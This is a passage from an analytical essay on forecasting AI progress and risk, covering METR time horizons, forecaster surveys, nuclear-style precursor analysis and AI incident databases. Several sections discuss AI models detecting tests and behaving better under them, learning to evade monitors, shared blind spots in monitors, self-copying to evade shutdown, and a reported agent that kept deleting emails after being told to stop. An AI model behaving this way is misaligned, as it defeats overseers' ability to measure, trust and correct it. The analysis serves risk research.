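After two years, AI's time horizon (the length of task it can do, measured by how long a person would take) is about a week in one scenario, two months in another and a year in the third. But after one year, the horizon under steady doubling is still less than twice the horizon under a ceiling, and that difference is within the uncertainty METR reported for Opus 4.5.

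The data can still refute some forecasts. A model with a five-hour horizon refutes the forecast that progress would stop at one hour, but it provides very little evidence about whether progress will stop at 50. Measurements like these are therefore better at ruling out an early ceiling than at showing that there is no ceiling. People who expect transformative AI need to show that there is no ceiling, or at least have a reason to think that it is high enough.

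### What METR's task horizons show

METR's time horizon is the closest thing general AI has to a chess rating. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each model on over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

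In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the old confidence intervals. It also calculated how quickly the horizon had been doubling, and the result depended greatly on the starting point. The last column below extends each trend from Opus 4.5 by five doublings, which would take the horizon from 320 minutes to about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

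| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 15 months |

A forecaster's choice of row depends on why progress sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a post on LessWrong, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed planned on a doubling every four months, and preferred to ignore data from before 2024 because it is hard to time people accurately on very short tasks. Both have sensible reasons, and the time horizons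 alone can't show which of them is right.

METR's estimates have also changed after publication. In March 2026 it published the note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and a correction that month reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the data file behind METR's page in October 2026 gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours (interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours), about 8 percent below the January figure. That revision is nearly as large as the gap between an exponential and a logistic curve at a tenth of the logistic's ceiling.

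The larger problem is that METR's tasks are too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model passes almost everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change it greatly.

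In June, METR published figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust. When Metavert read METR's page on October 6, the last logged update was still from May 8. The best public measure of the trend therefore stopped being precise for the strongest models when their horizons reached about two working days.

The 80 percent horizon is still short enough to measure. It was 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. These figures are good evidence that there was no ceiling close to the 2025 level, but weaker evidence about work outside software, where success is often harder to check.

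A task horizon also measures a model's abilities, not how the model will use them. A model planning the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes could have the same horizon as a safe one. METR's trend could therefore help forecast when AI will become powerful, but it would be of little help in forecasting whether the outcome will be good or bad.

### How well forecasters have read the trend

Forecasters have often changed their dates for intermediate steps while keeping roughly the same date for the endpoint. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared machine-learning researchers' answers to surveys in 2016 and 2019. In 2016 the researchers gave even odds that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In the 2019 survey that date was 2034, possibly because language models had improved so much. The date for human-level machine intelligence moved from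 2058 to 2060, although the two surveys defined it slightly differently.

Zhang and colleagues also matched the answers of 49 researchers who took part both times. Their date for the endpoint moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. Expecting faster progress on the steps could be consistent with expecting a later endpoint. The researchers may have concluded, as with Deep Blue, that a step such as writing a bestseller takes less intelligence than they had thought. Or they may not have considered what faster progress on the steps implied for the endpoint.

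Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

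They did much worse on questions about AI progress, where superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. Those figures come from a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, so they deserve some caution. If they are accurate, both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress over only three years, superforecasters more than experts.

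The accuracy results do little to settle the dispute about long-run risk, because experts and superforecasters were equally accurate in the short run. If one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been a reason to trust its estimate for 2100. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that experts gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters 1 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

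The superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to doubt their expectations about how fast AI will advance. It is a weaker reason to doubt their views on risk, which also depend on how well people would control a powerful system. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that questions due by 2030 should show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk.

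A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about METR's trend directly. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

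The experts also gave even odds that AI would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196 days, that would take about nine months and end in early 2027. METR calculated that doubling time for the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon may grow at a different pace. Still, the experts' date requires a sharp slowdown soon, and it would have been wrong to expect a similar slowdown in 2022.

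Their broader views moved more slowly. In 2025 the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. It asked again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This looks like the gradual persuasion that Grace described. In 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, named 2050 as the likely year. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

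Forecasters have therefore mostly underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. They might reasonably predict faster progress on the next benchmark, but the same correction may not apply to AGI or to economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these measurements and still expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

### Milestones that researchers named in advance

Naming a decisive sign before it appears makes it harder to dismiss afterwards. Field and colleagues asked interviewees which milestones or evidence would considerably change their views about automated AI research, and got an answer in 22 of the 25 interviews. More than a year later, some of the milestones have been reached, but for most of them it is still unclear whether they have been.

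AI systems had already succeeded in mathematics and programming contests by the time of the interviews, and one researcher put them at about the 99.99th percentile in both. Eight interviews mentioned programming ability. A professor in China said that a model able to write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. The conversion of Bun in 2026 involved fifty times as many lines, so it met this milestone on size. Whether it met the milestone in other respects is arguable, because an AI that translates a program has a working original to check its results against, and no set of tests can prove that half a million lines are all correct.

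Several researchers mentioned the 40-hour task horizon. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes about 1.3 doublings, or a little over five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Some model may therefore have passed this milestone by the autumn of 2026, but METR could not have confirmed it with its tasks.

Another interviewee wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains one reason this is hard to measure. Many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much a person has accomplished.

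Some of the milestones are demonstrations that would be easier to recognise. One researcher would be impressed by an AI that trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) almost entirely by itself, even if unreliably. A doctoral student wanted to see an AI propose a new training method and verify it on a model of about 30 billion parameters. The student expected progress of this kind within one or two years, and the two years have not yet passed.

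A company researcher described the loss of human understanding as a milestone reached in three stages. People would first be unable to understand how a model works, then lose the ability to read its reasoning, and finally be unable to follow even its best explanation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the first stage has already happened, because developers train models without knowing how they work. Hardly anyone treated it as a warning, perhaps because it didn't begin on a particular day.

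These cases illustrate a difficulty that a forecaster in the study raised about "red lines", thresholds meant to trigger a strong response from companies or governments. The more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. Anyone can check a medal or a line count, but critics can reply that the task was easier than it looked. A milestone such as "AI improves itself without human help" describes the danger better, but people could argue for years about whether it had happened.

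The same forecaster said that heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems would indicate a fast takeoff. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The reasons given for keeping the models internal were that a company would not want to help its competitors and might get more value from scarce computing power by using it for its own research.

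If companies keep their best models private, most of the other signals will become harder to interpret. METR can publish a time horizon only for a model it can test, and outsiders can't count the code that a secret model writes. If public models hardly improved for a while, that could mean that progress had slowed or that the best systems were no longer public. Many of the interviewees who doubted that red lines would work wanted companies to report how far they had automated their own research. Such reports would help outsiders tell a real slowdown from a hidden acceleration, though they wouldn't show where the trend ends.

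## What small accidents can say about large ones

The record of accidents is the natural evidence for how often AI causes harm, but it includes none of the worst accidents people fear. Engineers in other industries have the same problem. Very few reactor cores have melted, for example, so engineers estimate the likelihood of a meltdown from lesser events. Their methods depend on conditions that often don't hold for AI.

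### What a clean record shows

Suppose companies have run AI systems for 1,000 deployment-years without a disaster, where a deployment-year is one system in use for one year. If the chance of disaster is p in each deployment-year, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1,000. That falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 percent per deployment-year. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that if n trials produce no event, the rate is probably below about 3/n.

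This is an upper bound, not an estimate. A system that causes a disaster every 500 years would quite often produce the same clean record as one that never causes any. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 a year would take 300,000 deployment-years without a disaster. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and the rate is constant. A clean record is even weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, because no one would survive to record an extinction.

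### Adding up the near-accidents

Precursors, or close calls, provide information that a clean record lacks. For each one, an analyst estimates the escalation probability, the chance that it would have become a disaster given what had already gone wrong. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of disasters, and dividing it by the years of operation gives an annual rate.

Suppose the 1,000 deployment-years included ten precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating. The expected number of disasters is 10 × 1/1,000, or 0.01, so the estimated rate is 1 in 100,000 per deployment-year. This is 300 times lower than the bound from the rule of three, which would need 300,000 deployment-years without a disaster to give a bound that low.

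All of that improvement comes from the escalation probabilities. If each precursor had a 1 in 10 chance of escalating, the estimate would be 1 in 1,000 a year, and if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would be 1 in 10 million. None of the ten precursors escalated, which is consistent with either probability. It shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the average escalation probability was below about 26 percent. Using 26 percent in the formula gives a rate of 0.26 percent a year, only slightly lower than the 0.3 percent from the clean record alone.

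The escalation probabilities therefore have to come from other data, usually the failure rates of parts whose failures are frequent enough to be counted. Suppose a precursor leaves two safeguards in place, a pump that fails to start 1 time in 100 and an operator who misses the alarm 1 time in 10. If the two fail independently, the escalation probability is 1 in 1,000, and people can measure both failure rates without waiting for a disaster.

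### How the nuclear industry does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this method since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a committee that reviewed the commission's main study of reactor risk in 1978 and called for more use of operating experience. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made the case more urgent.

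Operators of American reactors must send the commission a report when certain things go wrong. For the first study, two analysts working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory screened about 19,400 of these reports from 1969 to 1979. They looked for unusual events, such as a total loss of outside power, and for failures of the systems meant to deal with them. They examined 529 reports in detail and classed 169 as precursors to severe core damage, including 52 they considered significant.

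When something had upset the reactor, the analysts estimated the chance that the remaining safety systems would all fail. When a safety system was broken but no event had yet required it, they also estimated the chance that one would. Suppose, hypothetically, that a backup pump is out of order for a tenth of a year, and that events requiring it occur on average once every two years. The expected number of such events during the outage is 0.05. If the last remaining safeguard fails 1 time in 100, the chance of core damage is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The NRC now counts anything with a chance of core damage of at least 1 in a million as a precursor, with some exceptions, and anything with a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor.

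The first study put the rate of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 70 reactors, that means one accident every three to eight years. In *Board Notification*, a memorandum that sent the findings to the NRC's licensing boards, Purple (1982) noted that the rate was much higher than past studies had estimated. About half the figure came from Three Mile Island, where the core was actually damaged. The other major contributors were a fire in a room full of control cables at the Browns Ferry plant and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco.

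A later NRC report described the first study as controversial because its estimate was so high. According to the study's preface, the figure could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. Some of that uncertainty came from guesswork. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reports that the analysts assumed staff would repair a failed system 90 percent of the time if they could easily do it from the control room, and 50 percent of the time if they had to go to the equipment. Moving a repair from the first group to the second makes it five times as likely to fail.

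Basin and colleagues, who worked for the company whose staff had written the study, still advised against treating its result as an absolute rate. They also advised against using it to predict the future, because each accident had led to changes in the plants. Purple expected that modifications the NRC had already required would address about 85 percent of the risk. A follow-up, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, found a lower rate for 1980 and 1981, as expected.

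Later experience supports the caution. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another case of severe core damage. At the first study's rate, we would expect at least six cases. The rule of three puts the rate since then below about 0.75 per 1,000 reactor-years, less than half of the study's lower figure. Either the estimate was too high or the changes made reactors much safer, and probably both are partly true.

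Basin and colleagues were more confident in the study as a way to rank events. Its method put Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco near the top, as experts would have expected. A regulator can use such a ranking to decide which weaknesses to fix first, even if every probability is off by the same factor.

### When minor accidents have different causes

A much older idea is to skip the analysis and count accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company reported that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have often drawn these figures as a triangle and concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top in proportion.

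Heinrich's ratio can be read as an escalation probability of 1 in 330 only if any of the 330 accidents could have turned out badly. Suppose a factory has 300 slips on wet floors each year and 30 faults in a tank of explosive gas, and only the tank can kill. If managers halve the number of slips, total accidents fall by 45 percent, but the risk of a death stays the same. Heinrich also relied on reports by supervisors, who generally blamed workers and did not investigate root causes.

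The mistake has had serious consequences. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. Falls and cuts have different causes from releases of flammable liquid, so the drop in injuries was little evidence that the risk of an explosion had also fallen.

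Small and large accidents sometimes share causes. Human error contributed to about 38 percent of the significant precursors in the first nuclear study. Forty years later, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) found that inadequate procedures and poor follow-up of known problems were the most common weaknesses behind the serious inspection findings. A company that neglects its procedures may well have more accidents of every size. But researchers have to establish that link for each kind of accident, and they can't do so by counting accidents.

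### Heavy tails

Even when small and large accidents have the same causes, we may learn little from the small ones about how bad the largest will be. Losses from accidents often have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. Some other quantities, such as human height, vary within a narrow range, so a sample of a thousand people gives a good idea of how tall the tallest person in a city is.

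Suppose there have been 1,000 AI incidents that each cost about $1 million, and that incidents ten times as costly are always a tenth as common. There should then be 100 that cost $10 million, 10 that cost $100 million and one that costs $1 billion, with roughly a 1 in 10 chance of one that costs $10 billion. If each step up is instead a fifth as common, the expected number of $10 billion incidents is 1.6. If each step is a twentieth as common, it is 0.006. These last two cases differ fourfold at $10 million (200 incidents versus 50) but 256-fold at $10 billion. All three cases assume that the pattern continues beyond the worst incident so far, and data on small incidents can't show whether it does.

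The NRC programme evaluated 63,005 events from 1969 to 2005, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports how many exceeded each level of severity. The last column of the table below gives the number of events in each range multiplied by the highest probability in that range.

| Chance that the event would lead to core damage | Number of events | Most they could add to expected accidents |
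| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 62,743 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 | 3.00 |

Three Mile Island counts as one full accident, and the other two events in the bottom row add at least 0.1 each, so these three events account for at least 1.2 expected accidents. The other 63,002 account for at most 0.62. Risk is similarly concentrated in more recent figures. Hunter found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65 percent of the total risk, so an analyst who overlooked them would have missed most of it. Overlooking two typical precursors would have changed the total by about 1 percent.

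This is why Hunter tracks both the number of precursors and their total risk. A year with many trivial faults may be safer than a year with one very close call.

### Whether the method works for AI

Precursor analysis could help with AI disasters of moderate size. A company worried that an agent might delete a hospital's records can plant harmful actions among the agent's ordinary ones and count how many the monitor misses. It can also test how often staff stop a bad action in time and how often backups fail. The nuclear analysts used the same sort of numbers.

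An existential catastrophe is different, because the last safeguard is people's ability to regain control of a powerful AI, and no one has a record of how often that fails. Someone who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that ordinary limits on what an AI can do will hold might give a serious incident a 1 in 10 million chance of escalating. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky might say 1 in 100. From the same ten incidents, they would calculate rates of catastrophe 100,000 times apart. The calculation would help them pinpoint their disagreement, but not resolve it.

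AI also changes much faster than reactors do. Basin and colleagues warned that changes in design and operation could make old failure rates irrelevant, and they were writing about machines that run for decades. Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments of a model and replaces it after four months. If nothing went wrong in those 333 deployment-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9 percent a year on the failure rate of a system that is no longer in use. That experience applies to the next model only to the extent that the two are alike. The modifications after Three Mile Island were all meant to make reactors safer, but a new AI model may simply be more capable. It may make fewer mistakes and also be able to do more damage with each one, so the number of precursors could fall while their escalation probabilities rise.

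Shared models create another problem, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose two monitors check an agent's work and each misses 1 harmful action in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same action about 1 time in 10,000. But if they run on the same model, and a tenth of the first monitor's misses come from a blind spot they share, both will miss it about 1 time in 1,000. An estimate that multiplies the safeguards' separate failure rates will then be about ten times too low. Hubinger's prediction about similar AI systems suggests that the agent and its monitors will often all come from one model, which could make the error larger.

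A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures share a common cause. If errors strike copies of a model at random, a thousand copies running for a year can reasonably be counted as a thousand trials, which seems to give AI an advantage over reactors. But if the danger is a flaw that would appear in every copy under the same new conditions, the year is closer to a single trial, and one clean trial shows only that the chance of disaster is probably below 95 percent.

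The most unusual difficulty is that an AI may behave differently when it recognises a test. A pump is equally likely to fail whether or not an inspector is present, so monthly tests show how reliable it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 task out of 100 when it doesn't detect a test, and in 1 out of 10,000 when it does. If it detects nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour about once in 900 tasks, roughly a ninth of the rate outside tests. If it detects 99 tests in 100, they will see about a fiftieth of that rate. The test record therefore looks better as the model gets better at detecting tests, which is a milder version of the problem posed by the treacherous turn.

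Developers could make this worse by accident. If they retrain a model each time a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn either to behave well or to avoid the monitor, and the number of recorded precursors will fall in both cases. That fall would be reassuring only if an independent check, such as a monitor not used in training, also found less misbehaviour.

These objections apply less to ranking incidents than to estimating a rate. Investigators could ask which safeguards failed in each AI incident, which held, and how many were left. An incident in which only one human reviewer stopped an agent deserves more attention than one in which three separate systems would have stopped it, even if nobody can put a probability on either.

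### What the AI incident counts measure

AI has no industry-wide equivalent of the compulsory reports that reactor operators file, and most of its public record comes from the news. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database largely from media reports and number each incident. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1,618. The largest groups were scams and impersonations (27) and political influence operations (25). Eleven incidents involved AI agents or cybersecurity, including one in which an agent reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails after she had told it to stop.

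The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software compiles it. It draws on Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had by the end of July. Hazards, which have done no harm yet, make up part of the difference. They include a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. Neither is a precursor in the nuclear sense, because no safeguard failed in either case.

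Reported AI incidents are increasing. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The security blog RockCyber cites the annual AI Index report's count of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years' totals. The database also tracks how long incidents take to reach the press.

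The number of reported incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often it goes wrong per use, and what share of the failures people report. Reported incidents rose 55 percent between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled and the share reported grew by half, the count would have tripled at a constant failure rate, so AI must have gone wrong about half as often per use. If use grew by a fifth and the share reported didn't change, AI went wrong 29 percent more often per use. The 55 percent rise is consistent with both cases, and neither accounts for how severe the incidents were.

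The number of incidents in a database can depend as much on how people collect reports as on what happened. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton, and 148 from May to July, a rise of 37 percent. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed manipulated videos in election coverage and then searched older local news for more. Without those 15, the rise would be 23 percent. The 148 also include incidents from as far back as 2020 and leave out several from late July involving AI agents, which he had not yet processed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

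One way to correct for growing attention is to divide the number of reported incidents by the amount of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD monitor, found that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events. The monitor's own page now describes the share as falling. The share is a better measure than the raw count, but it still depends on what editors find interesting. More articles about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower it even if AI were no safer. The mix of subjects also changes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes and found that coverage of some was growing relative to the rest, while coverage of others came and went or declined.

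A better denominator would measure use, such as the hours that agents spend on tasks or the miles that robotaxis drive. The nuclear programme divides by reactor-years, and the number of reactors is known. Even so, operators' reports are incomplete. Of the ten precursors that Hunter lists for 2024, one came from an inspection and had no operator's report. If an AI company's agent gets past a safeguard and does no damage, the company may be the only one to know, in which case journalists can't count the incident.

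The databases also count all the incidents they record equally. The OECD's list treats Claude's deletion of a professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, as one incident and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website as another. To weight incidents by their chance of becoming something worse, an analyst would need to know what permissions each system had, which safeguards it got past and what stopped it. News reports seldom include those details, so the companies would have to supply them.

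## How much near-term events would change forecasters' minds

Researchers can't yet calculate a rate of AI catastrophe from accident records, so estimates of the risk depend largely on judgement. In two studies, conducted mostly in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters which events before a catastrophe would change their estimates, and by how much. A few dozen people predicted their own reactions, and they may react differently when an event actually happens.

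### Value of information

An event could change a forecast enormously and still not be worth watching for, because it will almost certainly never happen. Value of information therefore combines the size of the change with its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability *p*, and gives some earlier event a probability *c*. If the event happens, her forecast of catastrophe becomes *p₁*, and if it doesn't, *p₀*. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and then take the average:

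Value of information = *c* × D(*p₁*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p₀*, *p*)

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The logarithms give weight to proportional changes in probability. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent doubles the risk, and the researchers thought such a rise was often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent.

The result is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the most that any question could be worth to the same forecaster, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This maximum equals the entropy of her forecast, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which measures her current uncertainty. The ratio is the "percent of maximum".

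*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does copy itself and avoid shutdown by then, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, her forecast falls to 15.7 percent. With logarithms to base 2, the first change is worth 0.0265 bits and the second 0.0089, for a probability-weighted average of 0.0150 bits. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.722 bits, so the question provides about 2.1 percent of the maximum.

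That figure understates how useful the question is. The answer would either raise Alice's forecast by 8 percentage points or lower it by 4.3, for an average change of 5.6 points. That is 17.5 percent of the 32 points by which the oracle would move it on average. The measure gives most of the weight to large changes, but several modest changes can matter to a decision even if each scores only 1 or 2 percent.

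Forecasters who are already nearly certain can't expect to change their minds much. A person's current forecast has to equal the average of their possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will ever raise it to 1 percent. The percent of maximum allows for this, so it can be used to compare people whose forecasts differ by a factor of hundreds.

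### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. The other eleven, mostly safety researchers, were concerned about AI. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

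Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and took part in video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might change someone's mind. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

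Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse by 2100. A collapse meant that the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

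The table gives the median percent of maximum for seven of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
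| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90 percent sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4 percent a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AI alone writes five journal review articles and five top-ten apps | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This shows whom they trust, but not what would change the first person's mind, such as what would make the first superforecaster worried.

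Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. Besides the last two in the table, they included whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed, and whether Democrats and Republicans would disagree sharply about AI as a priority. Several participants pointed out that the American economy had grown by 4 percent a year in the past, for example in the late 1990s, so they would not take such growth as a sign of anything unusual. By contrast, whether the economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070 scored 8.93 percent among the concerned, the highest of any question, but only 0.02 percent among the sceptics.

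Some questions probably scored zero because of their wording. The other two questions that scored zero were about Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Both groups considered the thesis important, but one of the questions required only four published demonstrations, which a concerned participant thought would be easy to produce. A question about developers shutting down an expensive AI because it had sought power scored above zero in both groups. Because the scores are medians, some individuals might change their minds even over a question that scored zero.

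Questions were more informative when each participant could choose their own. The median concerned participant's best question was worth 5.3 percent of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5 percent. Different people would find different events informative, so a single list of warning signs will seem weak to almost everyone.

### The question that would narrow the gap most

The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question should be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting the quick and detailed versions together.

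In the median pair, a sceptic whom the study calls Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent while Blake hardly moved, and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they found nothing, Yael would go down to 19.4 percent and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The study combined the pair's estimates of how likely the finding was, 15 and 31.5 percent, into a compromise of 22 percent, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question closes 5.35 percent of the disagreement.

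Even this small effect depends on the compromise. With Yael's 31.5 percent, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't consistently expect her forecast to fall. With Blake's 15 percent, it is 20.9. The 5 percent therefore assumes that concerned people have overestimated how soon AI will show these abilities. If they haven't, the question will not narrow the gap on average.

The sceptics would react more strongly than Blake if the evaluators did find something. The median sceptic would raise their risk forecast tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case where the evaluators find nothing by 2030 and the concerned group's median forecast falls from 25 to about 22.8 percent.

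The two groups' longer-term forecasts suggest why events before 2030 would do so little to change their minds. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halved population or widespread misery, the median sceptic gave 30 percent and the median concerned participant 40 percent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Someone who expects AI to become powerful but slow to displace humans can see it pass many tests without becoming more worried about this century.

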